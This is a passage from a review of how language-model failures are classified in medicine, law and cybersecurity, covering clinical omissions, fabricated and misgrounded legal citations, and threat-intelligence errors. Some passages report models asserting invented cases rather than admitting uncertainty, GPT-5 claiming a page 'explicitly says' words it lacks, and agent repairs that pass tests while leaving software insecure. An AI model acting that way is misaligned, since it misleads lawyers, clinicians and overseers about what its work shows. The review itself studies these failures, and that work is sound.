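One reason is that Braitsch and colleagues left incomplete work-up, missed key findings and incorrect diagnosis out of this taxonomy, because other parts of the benchmark already measured them. Those measurements also show omissions, which can leave a model's otherwise sound written reasoning resting on too few tests. Models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Models that requested more tended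 to score higher (correlation 0.69).

The evidence for anchoring is also weaker than it first appears. Of 323 initial diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully correct in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but the last round also required a more specific diagnosis. Many models named the right disease and missed its genetic subtype. If a model never asked for the genetic results, it had no contrary evidence to ignore, so its failure would not meet Croskerry's definition of anchoring.

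The paper also uses the borrowed labels somewhat inconsistently. It defines premature closure and search satisficing as cognitive biases. It then reports that "process errors", a separate group, were more frequent than biases, but names three biases as the most common errors. The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models being graded.

### Why omissions are hard to score

A grader can point to a wrong statement, but someone must decide what a complete answer contains before a grader can mark anything as missing. According to DeLucia and colleagues, some researchers compare an answer with a reference answer, some check whether it addresses all of the patient's questions, and others count only omissions that could lead to an unsafe decision or delay care. GPT-4o's answer about Tasmar fails by the first standard but would probably pass by the third for most patients.

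Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well LLM judges handle this problem in clinical notes that AI tools write from recorded consultations. In three published audits of such tools, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The team made altered copies of notes that matched their transcripts, removing a fact from some and adding or changing one in others. The judges read each note with its transcript and scored the note's quality.

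The results use AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms as the threshold for flagging a note changes. It's easier to understand as a comparison of two notes. Pick one flawed note and one sound note at random, and let $s$ be the judge's score, where higher means better:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{sound}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{sound}})$$

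An AUC of 1 means the judge always scores the flawed note lower, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUC covers every threshold, a judge can't improve it just by flagging more notes.

The best of eight simple judge designs had an AUC of 0.811 on wrong statements and 0.575 on omissions. This means it would rank a flawed text below a sound one about 81 times in 100 when the flaw was a wrong statement, but only about 57 or 58 times when it was an omission. At its chosen threshold, the judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the notes without them, which makes it almost useless for detecting omissions.

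These two AUC figures come from different material. The wrong statements were in MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts labelled by physicians, and the omissions were in the team's own notes. A closer comparison uses only the team's notes and pairs each altered note with its original. The same judge scored the altered note lower in about 94% of pairs with an added or changed fact and 63% of pairs with a missing one, counting ties as half. A Gemini judge showed the same gap. The main judges ran without extended reasoning to keep costs realistic, so current models may do better than these figures.

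Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes, and another caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most of the omissions. Omissions were especially hard to catch when the note repeated the fact elsewhere, because removing the main statement left a trace of it.

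This method works because the transcript contains everything the judge has to look for. When a patient asks a question, no such document exists, and the judge must know what good care requires. DeLucia and colleagues tested LLM judges on this harder task and found AUCs between 0.49 and 0.66. Even when a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one example, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

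Checklists written by the judging models did not help on the dataset where clinicians directly marked omissions, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.51. By contrast, NOHARM's automated grader, which starts from actions rated by physicians, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78). The tasks differ, but these results suggest that current judges are much better at checking for required items than at working out what those items are.

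### Does medicine need its own list?

The clinical taxonomies are a good argument that medicine doesn't need its own failure categories. None of the six classes in the cancer study contains a medical word, and a law firm could use all of them to describe mistakes in a brief. NOHARM's division into errors of omission and commission is just as general.

General category names also make sense to clinicians. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, used only hallucination, omission and incompleteness to label errors in models' reasoning about hospital records. A clinical expert reviewed a sample and found that at least 97% of the judge's flags in each category were correct. This supports the names more than the reported error rates, because it does not show how many errors the judge missed. GPT-4o's omission rate of 1.7% could be far too low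 if this judge had the same weakness as the judges Fox and colleagues tested.

The argument for a medical list is that general categories can be too coarse to act on. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) classifies errors in answers about clinical guidelines that have changed. Its classes include outdated advice, a mixture of old and new advice, a wrong dose or schedule, and advice for the wrong group of patients. All of these might count as factual errors in a general taxonomy, but an engineer would probably fix outdated advice by updating the sources and a wrong dose by adding a check on the number. Outdated advice also occurs outside medicine, however, since tax rules and building codes change too. Most of these classes could be subdivisions of a general category.

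Clinical judgement is harder to replace in deciding what belongs in a category and how serious it is. The same taxonomy separates a "critical qualifier omitted" from a "minor omission" by whether the missing detail materially changes the recommendation, and judging that requires medical knowledge. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of clinical details without written guidance, the kappa for agreement between them was only 0.18. With a written rubric, it was 0.66, although that figure comes from a different pair of models and a different set of details.

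Medicine therefore seems to need its own standards more than its own names for failures. Those standards are long and specific, with 4,249 rated actions for NOHARM's 100 cases and 17,688 criteria for a single type of cancer. They may not carry over from one condition to another. Leaving out a scan can be an error of omission in the work-up of throat cancer, but NOHARM gives unnecessary advanced imaging for a simple urinary infection as an example of an error of commission.

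## Which failures matter in law, and how far do they reduce to hallucination?

While doctors judge an answer by what could happen to the patient, lawyers judge it largely by its sources, because a court gives little weight to a statement of law unless a statute or an earlier decision supports it. Most research on legal failures therefore concerns citations, and much of it calls the errors "hallucinations", though some writers use the word more broadly than others.

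### What a legal citation does

A US case citation such as "*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" gives the parties, the volume and first page of the law report, the exact page relied on (the *pincite*), the court and the year. A lawyer who cites a case in support of a statement is making three claims: that the decision exists, that it supports the statement, and that it is still good law for the court hearing the case. These claims can fail in five main ways:

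- Fabricated case: no such decision exists.
- Wrong quotation: the decision exists but does not contain the quoted words.
- Misgrounding: the decision exists but does not support the statement.
- Overruled case: the decision supports the statement, but a later decision has rejected it.
- Wrong jurisdiction: the decision is good law somewhere else and does not bind this court.

Lawyers may cite a decision from another state to persuade a judge, so citing one is an error only if the brief treats it as binding.

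Courts already separate several of these failures. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, sanctioned two attorneys in *Whiting v. City of Athens* over more than 24 fake citations, quotations missing from the cited sources, and sources that did not support the stated claim. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court confirmed that a government lawyer's filing contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented earlier rulings.

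Lawyers cite some cases for purposes other than supporting a claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, worked with three legal analysts to sort citations by purpose. About 70% offered a case as the basis for a legal rule. The rest recorded the history of a case or gave background, comparisons or contrary views. A checker that required every cited case to agree with the text would wrongly flag one cited as a counterexample.

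### What counts as a legal hallucination?

Companies that sell legal research tools have sometimes defined hallucination narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, a chatbot that retrieves documents from the company's legal database and writes an answer from them. The claim is true in that the links lead to real documents. But *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) points out that by this standard, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations.

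Their Stanford study introduced a broader definition of hallucination, which covers any answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. An answer is *incorrect* if it contains any false information. The researchers checked citations only in correct answers. They called an answer *misgrounded* if a cited source does not support the claim or does not apply, and *ungrounded* if it gives no source for its key claims. An answer that makes a false claim and cites the wrong case therefore counts only as incorrect, so the results don't measure how common misgrounding is overall.

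This definition also covers failures that a general test would miss. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the documents the system retrieved. Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if those documents come from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it summarises them faithfully. They also found answers that relied on outdated law. For example, Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching vehicles, as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

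In spring 2024 the team put 202 questions to three commercial tools. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. A second rater relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the first on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). That is good agreement on whether an answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, but it doesn't show that lawyers would agree on the kind of hallucination.

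The definition excludes most omissions, which were the main source of severe harm in the medical consultations. The researchers counted an answer as correct if what it said was accurate, even if it did not fully address the question. A tool could therefore state a rule, leave out the exception that decides the client's case, and still have a low hallucination rate.

The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* estimates that "inapplicable authority" contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34% of Practical Law's and 23% of Westlaw's. The term covers sources from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute, and sources that a court had overruled. General tests of retrieval systems often assume that every document in the collection is true and applicable. That assumption fails in a law library, which deliberately keeps overruled decisions alongside the ones that replaced them.

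The study behind these rates predates Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* The newer tools have not ended the problem. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a defence lawyer used CoCounsel to draft appeal briefs without properly checking the output. The main brief contained inaccurate quotations and misrepresented holdings (what a court decided), according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. The Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment, as the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports.

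### A newer measurement

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems, each pairing one of two retrieval methods with one of four language models. The 317 questions covered the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and a national civil code in French. They split each answer into claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support at least one claim.

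By this measure, the share of answers containing a hallucination ranged from 8.3% for a system using GPT-5 on the civil code to 48.3% for one using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the GDPR. The choice of law mattered too, since the same GPT-5 system had a rate of 20.1% on the GDPR.

The strict rate is supposed to count only contradicted claims, the more serious kind. But for the best system on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate. This is impossible if both rates use the same judgements, because every contradicted claim should also count towards the ordinary rate. Until this discrepancy is explained, the strict figures are hard to interpret.

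The results also can't show whether legal tools have improved since 2024. Das and colleagues used different questions and a different definition of hallucination from Magesh and colleagues, and only three of their 317 questions depended on a particular jurisdiction or date. Das and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on human-written questions that contained a false assumption, while the tools Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on questions of this kind. This may be partly because Magesh and colleagues accepted a refusal as correct on these questions if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

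### The Princeton taxonomy

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton identified over 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations, partly from other public databases. They derived a taxonomy of five categories from court cases that discuss such errors. They then built a test of 1,300 short excerpts. 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the team inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, which the team checked by hand.

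The main test gave each model a set of tools for searching a free legal database and the web, and asked it to find the flawed passages. The team also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with its own way of working. The table shows the share of each error type that two of the systems found:

| Category | What is wrong | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
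| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100.0 | 83.8 |
| Incorrect pincite | Right case, wrong page | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words are not in the case | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Content misrepresentation | The case does not support the claim | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Across all types, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, a measure called *recall*. Its *precision*, the share of flagged passages that really were wrong, was only 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two and falls sharply if either is low:

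$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.408 \times 0.844}{0.408 + 0.844} \approx 0.55$$

Suppose a lawyer runs GPT-5 on similar excerpts containing 100 errors. It would flag about 207 passages, 84 of them real errors and 123 false alarms, and miss 16 errors. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset are wrong, so 100 errors would mean roughly 400 citations. Very roughly, the lawyer would have half as many items to check, but one error in six would remain in the brief. Most real briefs probably contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

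Claude Code had a better F1 score, 68.8%. In the same stack it would flag only about 83 passages, 63 of them correctly, but miss 37 errors. A court can sanction a lawyer over a single invented case, so a careful lawyer might still prefer GPT-5 despite its extra false alarms.

The 100% detection rate for non-existent cases is probably too optimistic. Liu and colleagues made sure these citations were false by using law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A chatbot's invented case often has a plausible reference, like the "28 F.4th 742" that the Ninth Circuit found, so a checker can't dismiss it just by recognising that the series is fake.

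Some of the false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test includes 132 correct citations that CourtListener, the free database, could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of these as errors, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. Wrong page numbers are also hard to catch because many free copies of decisions lack official page numbers. A better model would not fully solve either problem.

The taxonomy has no category for overruled cases or the wrong jurisdiction, although the Stanford study had found both two years earlier. One possible reason is the source material. A judge may well mention AI after finding an invented case, but has less reason to do so when a lawyer relies on an overruled one, because lawyers made that mistake before AI. Testing for overruled cases would also have been difficult, because CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law. Two taxonomies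 from the same domain can therefore differ simply because one team studied research tools and the other studied court filings.

Models still fabricate citations. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of citations that were fabricated or mismatched fell from about 25% in early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in the best GPT-4o version from 2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on naming the authorities a court had cited, without access to a database. None scored above 7 out of 100, and when they failed they nearly always named specific cases instead of admitting uncertainty. Some of those cases could have been real and relevant, so the share of failures that named specific cases is not a fabrication rate.

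### When the case is real but the support is missing

Checking whether a real case supports a claim requires reading the case, and Verma tested whether models can do this check. He took valid citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered them in three ways. The easy version replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and the medium version replaced it with another case cited in the same document. The hard version kept the case and changed only the page number. The model received the passage and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim.

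All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the easy errors. They caught 37% to 61% of the hard errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning missed 40% of the hard errors in opinions and 18% in briefs, and rejected 13% to 14% of valid citations.

In one example, a passage quotes a decision as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation points to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar. In about two-thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation attributed words to the page that were not there. When a missed citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a text search could have caught many of these errors.

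Verma then told the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 73% of hard errors in opinions, up from 60%, but it also rejected 20% of valid citations, up from 13%. The new prompt made the models more likely to reject any citation, valid or not.

The 40% figure is easy to misread because Verma presents the test as a way to study misrepresented cases, but each hard example cites the right case and the wrong page. In the Princeton taxonomy, this error is an incorrect pincite. A judge could often find the support on a nearby page, but would not find it anywhere in the case if the lawyer had misstated the holding. Some altered pages may also support the claim by chance, since the analysts' judgements matched the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

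Models do much better when they get the whole decision. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models full opinions from New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them, and asked whether the opinion supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It apparently also wrote the claims, so it may have had an advantage, but three others reached 93% to 95%.

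On average, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of contradicted claims and 15.4% of claims the opinion did not address. Much of this gap comes from one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted almost half of the unaddressed claims. Without it, the average for unaddressed claims falls to about 10%. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no gap between the two kinds of claim. These results and GPT-5's 83.2% on misrepresented content in the Princeton test suggest that strong models are better at spotting a misused case than Verma's hardest examples imply, provided they can get the full text.

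### Errors of legal reasoning

A legal answer can also go wrong without any citation. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, gave four models the text of 60 articles of Vietnamese law and asked them to explain each one in simple terms with a practical example. Five law students labelled errors in the 480 answers, using a taxonomy that Le had refined with legal experts. Their kappa before discussion was 0.72. They found 594 errors:

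| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Incorrect example (relevant, but with the wrong legal conclusion) | 110 |
| Misinterpretation of a legal term | 98 |
| Omission of exceptions | 85 |
| Omission of core elements | 80 |
| Oversimplification | 73 |
| Hallucination | 71 |
| Irrelevant example | 57 |
| Internal contradiction | 20 |
| Failure to use a cross-referenced article | 0 |

Hallucination, which Le defines as inventing information or legal consequences, accounts for only 12% of the errors. The two omission categories account for 28%. The most common error is applying the law wrongly to an example. This is close to "Legal/Regulatory Rule Misapplication", an ErrorAtlas sub-category that appeared despite ErrorAtlas's rule against names specific to a domain.

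The task explains part of this result. The models were given the law and did not need to find sources, so they were unlikely to invent any. The models are also old (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1), and practising lawyers might have found subtler errors than the students did. Still, Le's taxonomy shows that hallucination in the narrow sense can be a minor part of what goes wrong in legal work. Under the Stanford definition, a misinterpretation or an incorrect example would also count as a hallucination because it makes the answer incorrect, but an omission usually would not.

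### One brief, labelled twice

Suppose an Ohio lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a brief for a dismissed employee, and the draft contains five flawed citations. An evaluator with a general taxonomy might label all five "factual error". The obvious remedies would be to switch to a more accurate model or connect the chatbot to a legal database. The legal categories point to more specific ones:

| Flaw in the brief | Legal category | Possible remedy |
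|---|---|---|
| It cites a decision that does not exist | Fabricated case | Look up every citation in a database |
| It quotes a sentence that the judge never wrote | Wrong quotation | Search the decision for the exact words |
| It says a court required good cause for dismissal, when the court rejected that argument | Misgrounding | Have a person or a second model compare the claim with the full decision |
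| It relies on a decision that Ohio's Supreme Court later overruled | Overruled case | Check a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| It presents a California decision as binding in Ohio | Wrong jurisdiction | Filter sources by court, or label the decision as persuasive only |

Looking up every citation would fix only the first flaw. Under the general label, an engineer who added this lookup would see the number of factual errors fall from five to four but wouldn't know which kind had been fixed.

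Even a well-chosen remedy can hide an error instead of removing it. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the tool wrote the statement first and then left out any citation that Westlaw's citator had marked as bad law. The reader would then get the wrong rule without the citation that could have revealed the error.

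None of the five categories is unique to law. A medical answer can cite a study that does not exist, misquote a real one, or cite one for something it did not find. An overruled case resembles outdated clinical advice, and a decision from the wrong jurisdiction resembles advice meant for a different group of patients. The detection tools transfer much less well, since a citator can show that a court has overruled a decision but not whether a treatment guideline has changed.

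## Do failures in cybersecurity come from the model or from the threat data?

Security analysts use reports about cyberattacks for *cyber threat intelligence*, which means working out who is attacking an organisation, what the attackers may do next and how to stop them. The reports come from many companies and public agencies, they often disagree, and new evidence can quickly overturn them. Analysts have no single service like a legal citator for checking these reports.

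In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025, revised 2026), Meng, Tang and colleagues argue that LLMs fail at this work mainly because of the threat data, rather than because of problems such as hallucination. A model can repeat its source faithfully and still be wrong if the source is out of date or a better one contradicts it.

### One incident in four stages

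Meng and colleagues illustrate the work with a healthcare network that notices suspicious outgoing traffic to newly registered web domains. Earlier reports associate the domains with QakBot, a family of malicious software. The security team then goes through four stages:

1. Contextualisation: it matches its own logs to servers that earlier reports link to attackers.
2. Attribution: it connects the reuse of these servers to a group that analysts call TA577.
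3. Prediction: it uses the group's past behaviour to forecast that ransomware may follow.
4. Mitigation: it writes rules to detect the activity and decides which servers to patch first.

An early mistake can cause errors in every later step. If the team blames the wrong group for an attack, it will base its forecast on that group's habits and may patch the wrong servers first.

### How the researchers found and labelled failures

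The team tested eight general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and seven models with extra cybersecurity training. The 28 tasks drew on four benchmarks and on public databases of vulnerabilities and attacks.

Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so the team first had to decide which outputs had failed. It scored outputs by their similarity to an authoritative reference, using measures such as BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases. It then sorted them by score into bands of 5% and inspected a few from each band by hand to set score ranges for passes and failures. A program labelled the clear cases, and people checked those in between. The team stopped when the mix of failures was stable and further bands produced no new types. People had to inspect fewer than 1.5% of the outputs.

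Overlap in wording is a weak sign of quality. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmarks that reward it over the detailed, actionable insights analysts need. Two detection rules can catch the same software with little text in common. A summary that changes "patched" to "unpatched" could also score well and mislead its reader. Manual checks would catch some of these cases, but people reviewed very few outputs.

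The team then built an *induced taxonomy*, a set of categories derived from observed errors. People read a small random sample of failures and drafted categories. An LLM sorted the remaining failures into these categories or into "other". People read the "other" cases, added a category whenever they found a new pattern, and sent the failures back to the LLM. They repeated this until they found no new patterns in "other".

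For the final labels, four models each labelled every failure, then labelled it again after being given one another's answers. People decided the cases in which the models' labels differed or changed between rounds, which made up less than 1.8% of the total.

Failures labeled "other" can show where the draft taxonomy doesn't fit the data. But if the LLM forces an unusual failure into a familiar category, nobody reviews it and the loop can end too early. The written algorithm also sets a minimum for coverage and gives 0.6 as an example. If coverage means the share of failures with a named category, the loop could end with up to 40% of failures still outside the taxonomy.

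Meng and colleagues checked the labels by comparing the frequency of each category with its frequency in human annotation. The frequencies were close, at 15.5% against 15.7% for one common category and 10.0% against 7.6% for the category with the largest gap. This is weaker evidence than agreement on individual failures, because two sets of labels can have the same totals and still differ on many cases.

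### Three categories and 15 subtypes

The first main category is *spurious correlation*, in which a model treats things that occur together as if one explained the other. For example, a model may treat Mimikatz as evidence of one particular group, even though many groups use this widely available hacking tool.

In *contradictory knowledge* failures, the model mishandles disagreement between sources. After attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, some advisories said that patches fully solved the problem, while others warned that attackers could keep their access to a patched server. A system using Qwen, an open model, wrongly concluded from the first group that patching was enough.

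*Constrained generalisation* covers failures on new or unusual threats. For the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer product, the model relied on typical ransomware cases with a single victim. It failed to predict that the harm would spread through suppliers to organisations such as the BBC.

The 15 subtypes are more specific:

| Category | Subtype | What goes wrong | Frequency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
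| Spurious correlation | Co-mention bias | Links things because one report lists them together | 4.12 |
| | Exploitation bias | Reads too much into web addresses or files that attackers reuse | 1.87 |
| | Confounding factors | Treats context, such as region or industry, as a cause | 15.50 |
| | Skewed source | Relies too heavily on the best-represented sources | 6.31 |
| | Hierarchical metadata | Mistakes a catalogue of attack stages for a fixed sequence | 1.98 |
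| Contradictory knowledge | Temporal contradiction | Mixes up old and new evidence | 13.86 |
| | Conflicting reports | Chooses or blends accounts that disagree | 22.33 |
| | Semantic conflict | Misses that two names mean the same thing | 3.96 |
| | Divergent structures | Loses information when it combines different formats | 4.49 |
| | Misaligned standards | Mixes incompatible scoring systems | 1.85 |
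| | Counteracting generation | Gives evasive or unstable answers | 7.77 |
| Constrained generalisation | Distributional bias | Favours common threats, languages or regions | 23.34 |
| | Unseen patterns | Forces a new threat into a familiar pattern | 25.06 |
| | Overfitted reasoning | Applies a memorised shortcut | 10.02 |
| | Environmental unawareness | Ignores which systems a threat affects | 10.80 |

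The frequencies add up to 153% because one failure can have several labels. Some of this overlap comes from the definitions. The labelling instructions use the same error as an example of both hierarchical metadata and divergent structures, which belong to different main categories. In that error, the model reports a general attack tactic where the reference names a specific technique.

Counteracting generation also has two definitions. In one, safety training makes a model withhold a fact that an advisory has confirmed. In the other, contradictory evidence makes the model switch between answers. The first failure could happen even if every source agreed, so it is hard to blame on the threat data.

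### Testing the cause

Meng and colleagues tested their explanation by changing details that should not affect an answer. An attacker's methods are good evidence of who the attacker is, but the victim's industry usually isn't. They made several variants of each input, with changes to details such as the date or the industry, and measured how often the model's answer stayed the same:

$$\Omega = \frac{\text{number of variants with the same answer}}{\text{number of variants}}$$

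If a model names the same group for six of ten variants, Ω is 0.6. An answer that scores below a chosen threshold counts as fragile. The team also corrected answers by combining the model's predictions across all the variants and giving less weight to uncertain predictions.

This correction improved every model's score on every task, by 0.012 to 0.125 on scales from 0 to 1. Mixtral, an older open model, improved from 0.459 to 0.574 at detecting *false flags*, clues attackers plant to incriminate someone else.

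The gains suggest that the models had relied on irrelevant details, but they don't show that the threat data caused this. The sources were no more consistent or up to date than before, so the improvement came from using them differently. Combining several answers can also raise accuracy by itself. A fairer test would compare this method with one that combines answers to harmless rewordings of the same question.

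The test also wrongly treats dates as irrelevant, when a model can use them to tell which of two conflicting reports is newer. The team's own defence against outdated evidence uses dates to rank recent reports higher.

The defences offer better evidence about causes. Some change what the model retrieves, for example by grouping reports that agree with one another. Others change how it reasons, for example by making it ask whether its conclusion would survive a change of industry. The table shows how often selected failures remained in general-purpose models:

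| Subtype | Retrieval defences only (%) | Reasoning defences only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal contradiction | 4.25 | 10.45 | 2.55 |
| Conflicting reports | 6.82 | 14.56 | 4.15 |
| Environmental unawareness | 3.12 | 5.45 | 2.15 |
| Confounding factors | 10.45 | 5.65 | 3.12 |
| Unseen patterns | 19.56 | 11.45 | 7.85 |

Temporal contradictions occurred at a frequency of 17.53% in these models without any defence, and better retrieval removed about three-quarters of them. Reasoning defences worked better against confounding factors, which Meng and colleagues attribute to "flawed internal reasoning". This attribution is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that the threat data is the main problem, since confounding factors are by far the most common type of spurious correlation.

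In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) studied contradictory evidence under more controlled conditions. Four detection tools classified network traffic, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to reach a verdict from their outputs. On 300 cases in which the tools disagreed without any tampering, simple statistical rules were right at least 99% of the time. The model declined to answer 63% of the cases and got 37% right.

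This first comparison was unfair to Llama because only the rules could use the tools' measured accuracy. Zhang then built a system that settled the easier cases by vote. For the rest, it gave the model the accuracy figures and an independent check. Llama still declined to answer 85 of the 300 cases, while Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, resolved nearly all of the cases it received. The contradictions were real, but whether they led to a failure depended on the model.

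### Is missing knowledge the cause?

In tests by Meng and colleagues, the best general model beat the best model specialised in cybersecurity on 23 of the 28 tasks. The specialised models led on the other five, including building timelines and recognising reused infrastructure. This suggests that models don't fail mainly because they know too little about cybersecurity, since specialist training should help if they did.

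Size may explain much of this. Most of the specialised models have only 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the largest general models. The specialised and general models closest in size are CyberBase, a specialised model with 13 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, a general model with 14 billion. CyberBase scored higher on 18 of the 28 tasks. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that specialist knowledge helps and that the overall comparison hides this benefit.

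Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CTIConnect*, separate missing knowledge from poor use of evidence by testing ten models with and without access to sources. The models averaged 4.5% from memory on questions about links between public catalogues, such as the type of weakness behind a known vulnerability. They averaged 97% with a retrieval method that first translated the question into the other catalogue's vocabulary, so missing information accounts for nearly all of these failures.

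For other questions, the model had to identify the attack techniques or weaknesses described in a passage from a threat report. The same kind of help raised the average on these questions only from 49% to 58.5%. Ordinary retrieval even lowered GPT-5's score for identifying techniques from 0.83 to 0.74, because irrelevant catalogue entries ended up in its answers.

Cheng and colleagues also examined how well models used retrieved evidence in a sample of 100 questions. When retrieval found the right evidence, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89%, and two small models scored 61%. Better threat data would not have closed that gap, because both groups already had the right evidence.

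### Do other defensive tasks have the same failures?

Security teams also have to decide which automated alerts deserve attention. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a set of 1,247 alerts, including 225 from a simulated attack. The model could search the surrounding records before dismissing an alert or passing it to a human analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising its reasoning, and with each one the model missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

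They found three recurring problems:

- The model treated an empty search as a sign of safety. Under one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when they found something.
- Reviewing its own work made the model less accurate. One method corrected 25 wrong decisions and reversed 132 right ones.
- The model did not search consistently harder before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, even though nobody would look at a dismissed alert again.

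Ambiguous data explains very few of the failures. Only three of the 225 attack alerts came from log entries that looked identical to harmless ones. Of the attacks, 199 were caught by at least one of the five methods, so the data contained enough evidence to recognise most of them.

Tsegai and colleagues then reorganised the investigation without changing the model or the data. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Missed attacks fell to 3.1%. But the researchers designed this system after studying the mistakes competing systems made on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules, so it may do worse elsewhere.

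Models seem to do much better when they don't have to look for the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) supplied the relevant network recordings with each alert, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms. The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5 is a newer model and was tested on a different and much smaller set of alerts.

None of the 15 subtypes clearly covers the mistake of treating an empty search as proof of safety. It better matches premature closure and search satisficing, two of the biases that lead doctors to stop investigating too soon.

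Software repair has its own failure categories. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 AI agent repairs that passed their tests but left the software insecure. In 48.2% the agent omitted a necessary protection, in 30.6% it introduced a new weakness, and in 21.2% its protection was inadequate. These categories are much closer to medicine's omissions and commissions than to the threat intelligence taxonomy.

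Even studies of the same task use different categories. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) found that only 24.8% of 319 security patches were fully correct. The most common failure was valid code that applied the wrong repair strategy. *AgenticRepair* (2026) sorts 80 failures mainly by the step at which the repair went wrong, such as applying the patch.

Some failures in threat intelligence clearly come from the model. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can find *indicators of compromise*, traces such as web addresses that can reveal an attack, in malicious scripts. Several smaller models often copied an example from their instructions when they failed to find an indicator, an error that contradictory threat reports can't explain.

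### What is specific to cybersecurity?

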